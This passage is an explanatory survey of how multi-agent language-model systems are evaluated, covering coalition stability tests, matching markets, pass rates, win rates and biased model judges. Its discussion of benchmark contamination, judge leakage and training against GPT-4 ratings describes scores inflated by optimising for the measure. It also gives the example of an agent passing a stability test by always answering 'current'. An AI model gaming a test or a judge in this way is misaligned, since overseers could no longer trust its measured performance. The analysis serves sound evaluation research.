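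The comparison also exposed a flaw. With eight players, 122 of the 500 runs ended outside the core, compared with 15 of the 3,000 runs with other group sizes. In one of these games, every core partition puts players 2, 3 and 4 together. In a failed run, player 4 had already formed a coalition with player 1, while players 2 and 3 were in two other coalitions. The program considers at most two players or coalitions at a time, so it could not bring the three together. It had no acceptable move left, so a test that checked only whether the program had settled would have counted the run as a success.

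Vernon-Bido and Collins call their comparison "validation", but it is verification in the sense used here, because they designed the program to reach the core. Brute force also works only for small groups, because the number of possible partitions grows from 203 for six players to more than 1.3 billion for fifteen.

### Asking the agents whether they would stay

Guo and colleagues tested stability with six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. The agents formed coalitions to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay in its coalition or leave, and one agent could move. An episode ended when every agent chose to stay. If this had not happened within 30 rounds, the researchers counted the episode as unstable. They ran 400 episodes in each of six conditions, 2,400 in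 all.

The conditions differ in how the agents choose. In the researchers' own protocol, Coalition-of-Thought, the prompt shows an agent its current coalition and a candidate coalition, with the best score any member has in each skill. The agent then works through five steps:

1. It lists what each member contributes.
2. It identifies strengths and gaps.
3. It estimates how well each coalition would do the task.
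4. It assesses how much effort each coalition would spend on coordination.
5. It states whether it prefers the current coalition, the candidate or neither.

With standard prompting, the researchers asked the agent for a preference. With chain of thought, the agent reasoned step by step but without these particular steps. Self-consistency took a majority vote over several such chains. In the greedy condition, each agent joined the coalition that offered the most value per member at that moment. The last condition assigned coalitions at random.

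At the end of an episode, the researchers tested stability by asking each agent whether it would rather join any of the other coalitions or work alone than stay where it was. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer. They also measured accuracy by checking each coalition's answer to the task question, which its members decided by majority vote. In the table below, consistency is how often an agent gives the same preference when asked again.

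| Condition | Stable episodes, per cent | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.3 | – | 0.58 |
| Greedy | 52.1 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Standard prompting | 41.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Chain of thought | 58.4 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Self-consistency | 62.7 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought, mixed models | 73.2 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Coalition-of-Thought, GPT-4 only | 78.5 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Coalition-of-Thought, Claude only | 81.2 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
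| Coalition-of-Thought, Llama only | 62.3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The stability test repeats the question that ended the episode. A high score therefore means that the agents stopped asking to move within 30 rounds and gave the same answer when the researchers asked again. Agents often failed this test with standard prompting. In one episode, an agent kept joining and leaving the same coalition. Anyone who wants teams that settle down has reason to prefer the new protocol.

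But an agent could also pass by answering "current" every time, without reading the prompt. Six such agents would be consistent, and every partition of them would count as stable from the first round, even if it suited the task badly.

As evidence that consistency matters, Guo and colleagues report that it predicts the stability rate almost perfectly in a linear fit across the five conditions where they measured it (R² = 0.99). They also measured how well the agents' preferences matched the calculated values of the coalitions, and found that adding this measure hardly improved the prediction. However, the two measures had a correlation above 0.99, so five data points cannot separate their effects. The results would fit about as well with the view that better judgement makes coalitions stable.

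The researchers also compare the 73.2 per cent with a theoretical lower bound, which they calculate as

$$0.86^5 \times 0.98^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.35$$

The first factor is the chance that agents are consistent on all five close decisions, and the second is the chance that they are consistent on all ten easy ones. The third is the share of consistent episodes that reached stability. The researchers estimated this share from the experiment, so the bound already includes part of the result it is supposed to predict. Their theory alone guarantees only 0.38 for the third factor, which lowers the bound to about 15 per cent. The observed rate is far above both versions of the bound, so the comparison is a very easy test to pass.

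### What the printed formula implies

With only 203 partitions, one can also work out which are stable without asking the agents. The formula that Guo and colleagues used in their three-agent example gives a coalition *S* the value

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max_{i \in S} c_{i,k} - 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

Here *c* is an agent's score in one of the three skills, and |*S*| is the number of members in the coalition. The first term is the coalition's skill coverage and the second is its coordination cost. Each member gets an equal share of the value. The researchers print every agent's scores. They do not report the best share available at each coalition size, but anyone can calculate it from those scores.

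| Members | Best coverage | Coordination cost | Best share per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1.22 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 1.54 | −0.13 |

Even the weakest agent gets 0.51 alone, more than twice what any agent can get in a coalition. So every agent with a teammate would gain by leaving, and the only Nash-stable partition is the one in which all six work alone. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact skill scores, because even two agents who together covered all three skills perfectly would get only 0.32 each. It also holds under the four other cost settings tested.

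The agents behaved quite differently. With the Coalition-of-Thought protocol, the reported average was 2.8 coalitions per partition. Only one of the 203 possible partitions is stable by the formula, the one with every agent alone. It has six coalitions, and every other partition has at least one. If the average covers all the episodes, at most 36 per cent of them can have ended with every agent alone, but the reported stability rate is 73.2 per cent. At least half of the episodes counted as stable were therefore not stable by the formula. The reported rate for the random condition is also too high, at 28.3 per cent, because a partition drawn at random would be stable only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

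In one of the printed examples, an agent working alone joined two others because its mathematics complemented their factual knowledge, and the episode soon reached a partition that the researchers counted as stable. Under the formula, the move cut the agent's share from 0.57 to 0.04. But the printed prompt doesn't include the formula. It asks the agents to estimate performance and coordination costs themselves, and they may have estimated lower coordination costs than the formula uses.

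The experiment's code may also use a different formula or different scores from the printed ones. The researchers state that whenever an agent's shares in two coalitions differ, they differ by at least 0.082. But under the printed formula, the first agent's shares with the second and third agents differ by only 0.003. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the safest reading of the 73.2 per cent is that the agents said they would stay. It doesn't establish that staying was in their interest by the study's own measure of value.

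### Reported and assigned preferences

A stability score can be a real finding if researchers fix the agents' preferences before the experiment and use those preferences to judge the result. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer a job at the bank to one at the shop, and both employers prefer Ana. Each applicant submits a ranking, and a program runs the Gale–Shapley deferred acceptance procedure. If both applicants rank the jobs honestly, Ana gets the bank job and Ben gets the shop job.

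Now suppose Ana lists the shop first by mistake. She gets the shop and Ben gets the bank. This matching is stable for the submitted rankings, as Gale and Shapley's proof guarantees. But it isn't stable for the real preferences, because Ana and the bank would both rather have each other. A score based on submitted rankings would be 100 per cent in both cases, and only a bug could lower it. A score based on real preferences also depends on which rankings the applicants submit, which no proof about the procedure can establish.

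Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) ran an experiment of the second kind in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* They created markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies, and gave every agent a preference list that all the others could see. In some markets, the agents negotiated in ordinary language for up to 30 rounds. In the others, the agents on the proposing side submitted rankings to one of five matching procedures, including deferred acceptance, and could submit a ranking that differed from their preference list.

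The researchers used two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) and five sets of preferences. This made 30 combinations for each type of market, and they ran each combination 100 times.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 per cent of the trials in every combination. When agents negotiated with random partners each round, the rate never exceeded 60 per cent. When the proposing agents chose whom to talk to, most combinations stayed below 70 per cent, although three reached 99 or 100 per cent. Deferred acceptance always produces a matching that is stable for the submitted preferences, so its scores below 100 per cent imply that the researchers judged stability by the assigned preferences instead.

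Much of the result depends on whether agents report their rankings truthfully. Under deferred acceptance, an agent on the proposing side can never gain by submitting a false ranking, yet in an earlier experiment only about 55 per cent of human subjects told the truth. With the same two sets of preferences, the language-model agents told the truth 95 per cent of the time on average. Theory alone could not have predicted this, because top trading cycles, another of the five procedures, also gives agents no reason to lie, and the truth-telling rate for Gemini agents there was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent.

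Hoshino and colleagues also noticed that some agents named matching procedures and their best strategies, although the prompts did not. The agents' honesty may therefore come partly from textbook knowledge, and might not carry over to an unfamiliar procedure. The finding is about whether the agents end up in stable matches, and the experiment gave the matched pairs no work to do together.

Kong, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling and Solving Stable Matching under Probabilistic Preferences with Large Language Models*, use the same model of behaviour to form matches and to score them. They start from ratings that people gave one another at speed-dating events. From the yes-or-no answers of language models, they estimate the probability *p* that a person would leave one partner for another. Their method runs deferred acceptance, but each person who receives a proposal accepts or refuses it at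 random with this probability. They then score a matching *A* by its expected number of blocking pairs, which are pairs who would both leave their partners for each other:

$$\mathrm{EBP}(A) = \sum_{(m,w) \notin A} p_m(w)\,p_w(m)$$

Kong and colleagues report that their method gives more stable matches than ordinary deferred acceptance, which uses only the ratings. Random refusals could have made the matches worse, so this result was not guaranteed. But both methods are scored with the estimated probabilities that only their method uses, which gives it an advantage. The score is a reasonable sanity check on the method. To show that real couples would stay together, the researchers would need to observe real couples.

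### Stability and the quality of the outcome

A stable partition can still be a poor one. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who prefer to be grouped with similar agents, such as runners who train with others of similar pace. Suppose four runners take five minutes per kilometre, four take seven, and there are coaches for two groups. Each runner wants to minimise the largest difference in pace between themselves and anyone else in their group.

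If each group has two fast runners and two slow ones, every runner faces a difference of two minutes. Switching groups wouldn't help, because the other group has the same mix. The partition is therefore stable, but the differences add up to 16 minutes across the eight runners. Putting all the fast runners in one group and all the slow ones in the other would reduce the total to zero.

Economists measure this problem with the "price of anarchy", the total cost of the worst stable partition divided by that of the best possible partition. De la Haye and colleagues prove that a stable partition always exists in their games, but the price of anarchy has no upper limit in most versions. They add that their worst cases look somewhat artificial, so practical losses may be much smaller.

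The best partition can also fail a stability test. In another of their examples, seven agents have the values 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 8, and may form at most two groups. The best partition puts the three agents with value 1 together and the other four together, for a total cost of 14. But the agent with value 4 is four away from the 8s and only three away from the 1s, so it moves to the group of 1s. The new partition is stable but has a total cost of 18, so choosing between the two partitions by stability would mean choosing the worse one.

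Deferred acceptance has a similar drawback. In two of the five sets of preferences that Hoshino and colleagues used, honest rankings lead to a stable matching even though another matching would be better for some proposers and worse for none. They also cite a study of school admissions in New York, which found that about 5 per cent of students could have gone to a school they ranked higher.

In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, stability and accuracy mostly rise together across the six main conditions, with a correlation of about 0.93. The exception is the greedy condition, which is more stable than standard prompting (52.1 against 41.8 per cent) but less accurate (0.69 against 0.72). Among teams that all used the Coalition-of-Thought protocol, teams of Claude agents were the most stable, at 81.2 per cent of episodes, but they were less accurate than mixed teams (0.74 against 0.81), which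 were stable in 73.2 per cent.

The relationship reverses completely when the researchers vary the number of skills that the task requires:

| Skills required | Stable episodes, per cent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.4 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 63.5 | 0.89 |

Guo and colleagues recommend mixed teams for complex tasks, accepting some loss of stability in return for greater capability. They could recommend this only because they had also marked the answers. If they had measured only stability, they would have recommended the teams of Claude agents.

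## Pass rates and win rates as external benchmarks

Guo and colleagues added an external benchmark, a test that researchers score without using the objective, by marking the agents' answers. Shao and colleagues report two external benchmarks. The pass rate for programming is based on whether a team's code passes its tests at the first attempt, and the win rate for debating is the share of contests that a judge awards to one side.

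Neither the pass rate nor the win rate uses the manager's predictions or the tolerance. Matching therefore doesn't guarantee a rise in either, so a rise can be evidence that the method helps.

This separation would be lost if the matching used the test results. The researchers don't report which tasks, if any, they used to set the engineers' ability scores. If they used the benchmark problems, the method could have picked engineers who had already solved them.

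### How pass rates work

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, one of the two collections in the 2024 study. They wrote its 164 problems by hand. Each problem gives a function's name and describes what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the function without seeing the tests, which average 7.7 per problem. A computer then runs the tests, and the solution counts only if it passes all of them.

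The tests check what the code does, so a correct program passes however its author wrote it. An older approach scored programs by how closely their text resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate *n* programs for a problem, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate

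$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then average the result over all the problems. The first bracket counts the ways of choosing *k* programs from the failures, and the second counts the ways of choosing *k* from all *n*.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them pass. There are ten ways to choose two of the five programs, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.70. The shortcut of squaring the failure rate and calculating 1 − 0.6² gives 0.64, which is too low because it allows the same failed program to be chosen twice. The error shrinks as the number of programs grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 programs are correct. For ten attempts, the shortcut gives 0.944 and the exact formula gives 0.948.

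When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*. If a team submits one program per problem, Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves. Researchers still use this measure for teams of agents. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), for example, reports Pass@1 on hidden tests. During training, it also tracks how closely programs resemble a reference solution, but it never uses that score to choose a model.

Extra attempts can raise a pass rate a great deal. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8 per cent of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 72.3 per cent with 100. Extra attempts also help when only one program can be submitted. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7 per cent of the problems when it wrote one program for each, and 44.5 per cent when it wrote 100 and submitted the one to which it assigned the highest average probability. This gain of almost seven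 points came from extra computation by a single model working alone, without seeing the tests.

### The programming results

Shao and colleagues compare the original MetaGPT with two teams that use matching. Pass@1 is in per cent.

| Team | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Order-1 manager, with matching | 87.2 | 88.2 |
| Order-2 manager, with matching | 90.0 | 90.4 |

They define Pass@1 as the percentage of test cases that the code passes at the first attempt, whereas the usual definition is the percentage of problems for which the code passes every test. A program that passes seven of eight tests scores zero under the usual definition and 87.5 per cent under theirs. When Chen and colleagues tested Codex on another collection of problems, they rejected the share of tests passed as a measure and counted only fully correct programs.

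The HumanEval figures don't settle which definition the researchers applied. The figures of 85.4 and 87.2 per cent fit a count of problems (140 and 143 out of 164), but 90.0 per cent does not, because 147 problems would give 89.6 per cent and 148 would give 90.2. The 90.0 figure may be an average over several runs, a share of test cases or a rounded number.

The paper contains no significance test, but its percentages are enough for a rough one. If the scores do count problems, the 4.6-point gain on HumanEval amounts to seven or eight problems. Dividing the gain by the typical size of a chance difference gives

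$$z = \frac{0.900 - 0.854}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.900 \times 0.100}{164} + \dfrac{0.854 \times 0.146}{164}}} \approx 1.3$$

Researchers usually want a *z* of about 2 before they rule out chance. Two equally good teams would differ by at least the observed amount about one time in five.

This calculation treats the two teams as if they had worked on different problems. Because they worked on the same ones, a paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires the results for each problem. The published totals fit more than one set of such results. If the matched team solved everything that MetaGPT solved and eight more problems, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is below 1 per cent. If it solved 16 problems that MetaGPT missed but missed eight that MetaGPT solved, the net gain is the same but the probability is about 15 per cent.

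On MBPP the gain is 3.9 points. The study doesn't report how many MBPP problems it used, and by the same rough test the gain would reach a *z* of 2 only with more than about 500. The three teams rank in the same order on both collections, which is some evidence that the teams differ, though equally good teams would produce matching rankings one time in six.

Even a gain too large to be luck might not be caused by matching. The managers of the two matched teams, unlike MetaGPT's, are also instructed to predict what the engineers will do. Those instructions may lead to better plans whoever is on the team, much as extra attempts helped Codex. To separate the two causes, the table would have to include an unmatched team whose manager has the same instructions. The researchers ran such teams and report their fraction of trust members (FTM), but not their pass rates.

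More than half of the gain on each collection is the difference between the two matched teams (2.8 of 4.6 points on HumanEval and 2.2 of 3.9 on MBPP). Both teams used matching, so matching alone can't explain that difference. Perhaps a manager of order 2 is useful only with a well-matched team, as the researchers believe. It may also just benefit from writing a second plan.

### Contamination, saturation and faulty tests

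A pass rate can be misleading even when it is independent of the objective a method optimises. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used programming benchmarks, which consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem report and changes the code to fix it, and hidden tests check the result.

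OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems:

- 35.5 per cent had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- 18.8 per cent had tests that were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
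- 5.1 per cent had other faults.

These percentages apply only to the problems that models tended to fail, and amount to about 82 faulty problems. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score on the full benchmark would be 83.6 per cent. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the faulty problems may explain part of this apparent slowdown.

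Contamination instead makes scores too high, because the model has seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI used one model to question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the benchmark, and each of the three reproduced details of some problems or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the release notes for the parameter that the tests required. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

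The audit didn't cover HumanEval or MBPP, but HumanEval has been open to contamination since 2021. Chen and colleagues wrote new problems because Codex had trained on much of the code on GitHub, including solutions to existing exercises. They then published the new problems on GitHub, where developers of later models could collect them for training.

When two teams run on the same model, memorised solutions help both, so the comparison remains fair, but fewer problems are left on which teamwork could make a difference. Saturation, when scores approach the maximum, has the same effect. MetaGPT failed only about 24 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The order-2 team's 4.6-point lead is equivalent to solving nearly a third of those, which sounds more impressive but describes the same few programs. The study doesn't specify which model produced the pass rates, or whether all three teams used the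 same one. If they didn't, the gap could be due to the models.

### How win rates work

A computer can't test whether a speech is good, so a judge has to compare the two sides and pick a winner. The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, a language model. The win rate also depends on how the researchers handle ties and on the order in which the judge sees the two sides.

If the judge has to name a winner, the win rate doesn't show how many contests were tied. A 60:40 split could come from a judge with a clear preference every time, or from one that prefers the first side in 20 per cent of contests, sees a tie in the other 80 per cent and tosses a coin. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that the number of ties can't be recovered from forced choices, so they let the judge declare a tie.

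Many language models also favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. To correct for this, researchers show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, θ is the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and β is its preference for the first position. The log-odds, which are the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, are then

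$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

where the first expression applies when A comes first and the second when B does. Adding the two removes β and leaves the preference. For example, suppose a judge picks A 80 per cent of the time when A comes first and 40 per cent of the time when it comes second. Without the effect of position, it would pick A 62 per cent of the time. A researcher who tried only one order would report either a clear win for A or a loss.

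A win rate also depends on how researchers count the pairs for which a judge's verdict changes with the order in which it sees A and B. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. It picks A in both orders for 40 of them, picks B in both orders for 30, and changes its verdict for the other 30. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only when both orders agree, which gives A a win rate of 40 per cent. Counting the changed verdicts as ties, each worth half a win, gives 55 per cent. Leaving those pairs out gives 57 per cent.

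Controlling for order takes more work with debates than with pairs of answers, because each speech responds to those before it, so researchers can't just rearrange the transcript. They have to rerun the debate with the other side speaking first, and preferably once more with the teams arguing the opposite positions. Shao and colleagues mention neither step and don't explain how they treated ties.

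### The debate results

The debaters all ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and argued about whether to abolish the death penalty. The affirmative side, which argued for abolition, changed between settings. The negative side always had three debaters without theory-of-mind instructions, and chose two at random for each speech. A version of GPT-4 judged the outcomes. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the smallest whole numbers that match all three percentages.

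| Affirmative side | Win rate, per cent | Equivalent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No theory of mind, random speakers | 62.22 | 28 of 45 |
| Orders 0, 1 and 2, random speakers | 64.44 | 29 of 45 |
| Orders 0, 1 and 2, matched speakers | 68.89 | 31 of 45 |

The study reports eleven debates but doesn't explain how they could produce 45 verdicts. One verdict per debate would give rates in multiples of about 9.1 per cent, and one per round would give 55 verdicts.

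This experiment includes the comparison that the programming table lacks, because the second and third settings both have theory-of-mind instructions but only the third has matching. However, those two settings differ by two verdicts, and the first and third differ by three. If the 45 verdicts were independent, the three-verdict gap would have a *z* of about 0.7, and two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about half the time. If several verdicts came from the same debate, the evidence is weaker still. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect the size of the one reported for matching would require nearly 1,800 independent verdicts per setting.

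In the first setting, the two sides had the same model and the same instructions, yet the affirmative side won 62 per cent of the verdicts. This could be luck, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 14 per cent of the time. Or the judge may have found the case for abolition more convincing. That preference would distort the comparison little, because it would help the affirmative side in all three settings. A preference for longer speeches or a certain style would distort it more if the theory-of-mind instructions changed how the debaters wrote.

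### Biases of language-model judges

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of real online debates. GPT-4's verdicts matched the audience's vote in up to 86 per cent of cases, and GPT-3.5's in up to 82 per cent. Two of the researchers judged a smaller sample and matched the vote in 77 and 79 per cent of cases. The models' verdicts are therefore some evidence of how an audience would vote.

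But the verdicts also depended on which side spoke last. Liu and colleagues assembled a set of debates in which each side had won half the time, whichever side spoke last. With one pair of labels for the two sides, GPT-3.5 chose the side in favour of the motion in 61 per cent of debates when that side spoke last, and in 33 per cent when its opponents did. GPT-4 also favoured the side that spoke last. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to name the loser instead of the winner, its accuracy dropped to 38 per cent. Shao and colleagues had the sides take turns to speak, but don't report which side spoke last.

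Judges can also favour a position in the prompt, but not always the same one. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to favour whichever side the prompt named second. Zhang and colleagues detected order effects when GPT-4o-mini compared summaries. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first position by 4.74 per cent. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) claims that models overwhelmingly prefer the first option, but this can't be a general rule. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the effect varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so researchers need to measure it for their own judge.

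Win rates can also reflect a judge's preference for longer responses. In *MTalk-Bench*, model judges favoured longer responses by 17.3 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent for human judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that, in early experiments, its researchers struggled to tell whether a change had improved the debates or just made the arguments longer. The same question applies to Shao and colleagues' 2024 study, in which debaters had to predict their teammates' arguments before writing their own. The study doesn't report how long the speeches were.

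Judges may also favour their own writing. This is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. If a model ranks its own answer first and other models rank the same answer third on average, the difference suggests bias. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

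This last bias probably matters little in Shao and colleagues' debates, because both sides ran on the same model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* gives the same reason for using GPT-5.1 to compare answers GPT-5.1 had written, and checks a sample with a judge from another company. Neither precaution would be enough if researchers had tuned a system to score well with its judge, since the win rate would then be part of the objective.

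### When one member does all the work

A pass rate measures only the finished program. HumanEval problems usually need a few lines of code, so one good engineer can write the whole solution. A team in which one engineer solves 90 per cent of the problems and three do nothing gets the same score as a team of four who solve 90 per cent by dividing the work and correcting one another's mistakes.

Shao and colleagues don't report what each engineer contributed, or how many problems one engineer could have solved alone. If the engineers differed in skill, the pass rate could have risen because the matching, which breaks ties by skill, gave the work to a better programmer.

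The choice of speakers could also have affected the debates. Choosing two of the three debaters at random would pair the order-1 and order-2 debaters a third of the time. The study's "cooperation rate" for these two was still only 18.2 per cent in the fifth round. If this rate counts how often the method paired them, they spoke together less often than they would have by chance, and the order-0 debater usually spoke with one of them instead. The extra wins could then have come from a change of speakers, even if no debater worked better with a partner.

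## When an outside measure stops being independent

Pass rates and win rates start out separate from the manager's predictions, but they can lose that separation. If researchers try twenty versions of a matching method and publish the one with the best pass rate, the pass rate has become part of what they optimised. Independent evidence has to meet three conditions:

- Separate calculation: researchers can calculate the measure without the objective or anything derived from it.
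- No role in selection: nobody used the measure to choose or tune the method, including its settings and the version that appears in the results.
- Separate errors: whatever makes the objective too generous to a system doesn't also make the measure too generous.

A measure can meet one condition and fail another:

| Measure | Separate calculation | No role in selection | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
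| Fraction of trust members (FTM) on new rounds | No | Yes | No |
| Pass rate on the problems used to pick the best of twenty versions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Win rate from a new judge that overrates long speeches, as the judge used in training did | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pass rate on new problems, checked once at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shared errors are the hardest of these faults to notice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give a formula for the damage. Let *b* be the amount by which the judge used in development overrates a system. An audit is a second measurement that plays no part in development, and λ is the share of the first judge's bias that the audit also has. If the audit's other errors average out to zero, then

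$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[b(\text{final}) - b(\text{initial})\right]$$

where both gains are expected values. Suppose a judge likes long answers, and training lengthens the answers until the judge overrates them by 5 points instead of 1. If the auditor has half of that bias, the audit overstates the gain by 2 points. A bias that stayed at 5 points throughout would cancel out. Choosing an auditor from another company doesn't guarantee a λ of zero, because models from different companies can have the same weakness. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program's tests or a panel of experts.

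### Search systems that contain their own judge

At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a regular evaluation of search technology, both people and a language model graded search results. The model, run through a toolkit called Umbrela, graded each document's relevance to a query. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) used these grades to simulate what happens when a search system contains the judge that will score it.

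They scored each of the top 60 systems on NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant documents come first. They calculated it once from Umbrela's grades and once from the human grades. Then they reordered every system's results by Umbrela's grades and calculated both scores again.

| | Original systems | Reordered by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two rankings of systems (Kendall's tau) | 0.84 | 0.63 |
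| Pairs of systems that Umbrela and people put in opposite orders | about 8 per cent | 18 per cent |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree, minus the share on which they disagree. Among the top 20 reordered systems it fell to 0.44, so Umbrela's grades and the human grades ranked about 28 per cent of pairs in opposite orders. These top systems matter most to a researcher who wants to claim the best result. Twelve reordered systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's grades, which is nearly perfect, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human grades.

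The reordering generally raised the human scores too, however, so a developer has good reason to build a judge like Umbrela into a search system. The developer then needs a different judge to score that system.

The simulation is an extreme case because it used the same grades to reorder the documents and to score the results. After reordering, a system could no longer lose marks under Umbrela's grades for putting documents in the wrong order, only for failing to find good ones. Reordering also made the best twelve systems more alike. Their human scores differ by at most 0.04, so some of the disagreement about their order may be noise. But the original data contain a milder, real case. One of the submitted systems already used a language-model judge, and it scored 0.81 by Umbrela's grades and 0.63 by the human ones.

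Judge leakage, in which a judge's signal gets into the system under test, can also happen by accident. Dietz and colleagues point out that developers who have never seen the judge may still train on data it labelled, or adopt the same rules of thumb. An answer key written by people does not prevent leakage if a language model can guess its contents.

Human grades can also lose their independence. Assessors who see a model's grade before giving their own are much more likely to agree with it, even when it is wrong, and they check less carefully as they tire. Dietz and colleagues suggest planting wrong grades to see whether assessors notice them. They also recommend reserving one family of models for judging, and hiding the judge's identity and instructions from developers.

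### Social agents trained on GPT-4's ratings

SOTOPIA is a simulated social world in which two language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. GPT-4 or a human rater then scores how far each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, used GPT-4's scores to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, in two ways:

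- Behaviour cloning: the model learns to imitate conversations between GPT-4 agents, filtered by GPT-4's ratings.
- Self-reinforcement: the model trains on the 20 per cent of its own conversations that GPT-4 rated highest for each task.

Each version then talked to a GPT-3.5 agent on 14 hard tasks that had not appeared in training. GPT-4 and human raters both scored 28 conversations per model.

| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
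|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

After full training, the model gained 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings but only 1.40 in human ratings. GPT-4 rated it almost level with the GPT-4 agent, while human raters put it nearly a full point behind that agent.

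The human ratings are uncertain because they cover so few conversations. The 1.40-point gain narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and the shortfall against the GPT-4 agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). But people also rated the trained model significantly more believable, better at maintaining relationships and more respectful of social rules. The researchers had selected the training conversations only by goal completion, so these improvements are good evidence that training helped.

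Wang and colleagues attribute the widening difference to optimising for GPT-4's ratings. Behaviour cloning raised the difference from 0.36 to 1.27, and self-reinforcement then added only 0.15. Behaviour cloning also teaches a model to write like GPT-4, so part of the difference may come from GPT-4 rating its own style more highly, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of optimising for the ratings.

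It was sensible for the researchers to train on goal completion, because earlier work had found that GPT-4 agreed with people more closely on this score than on SOTOPIA's six others. But that work checked agreement on agents that hadn't been trained on GPT-4's ratings. As Goodhart's law would suggest, the agreement was a poor guide to how well GPT-4 would judge agents once its ratings became the training target.

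The later *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) made the training signal more detailed. A language model assigns every utterance a credit between 0 and 1 for its part in the outcome, and the method multiplies this credit by the goal score for the whole conversation. An utterance with a credit of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 9 earns 4.5. The method also rewards utterances for building relationships and seeking knowledge. A reward model learns to predict the combined score from the conversation so far, and the agent trains on those predictions.

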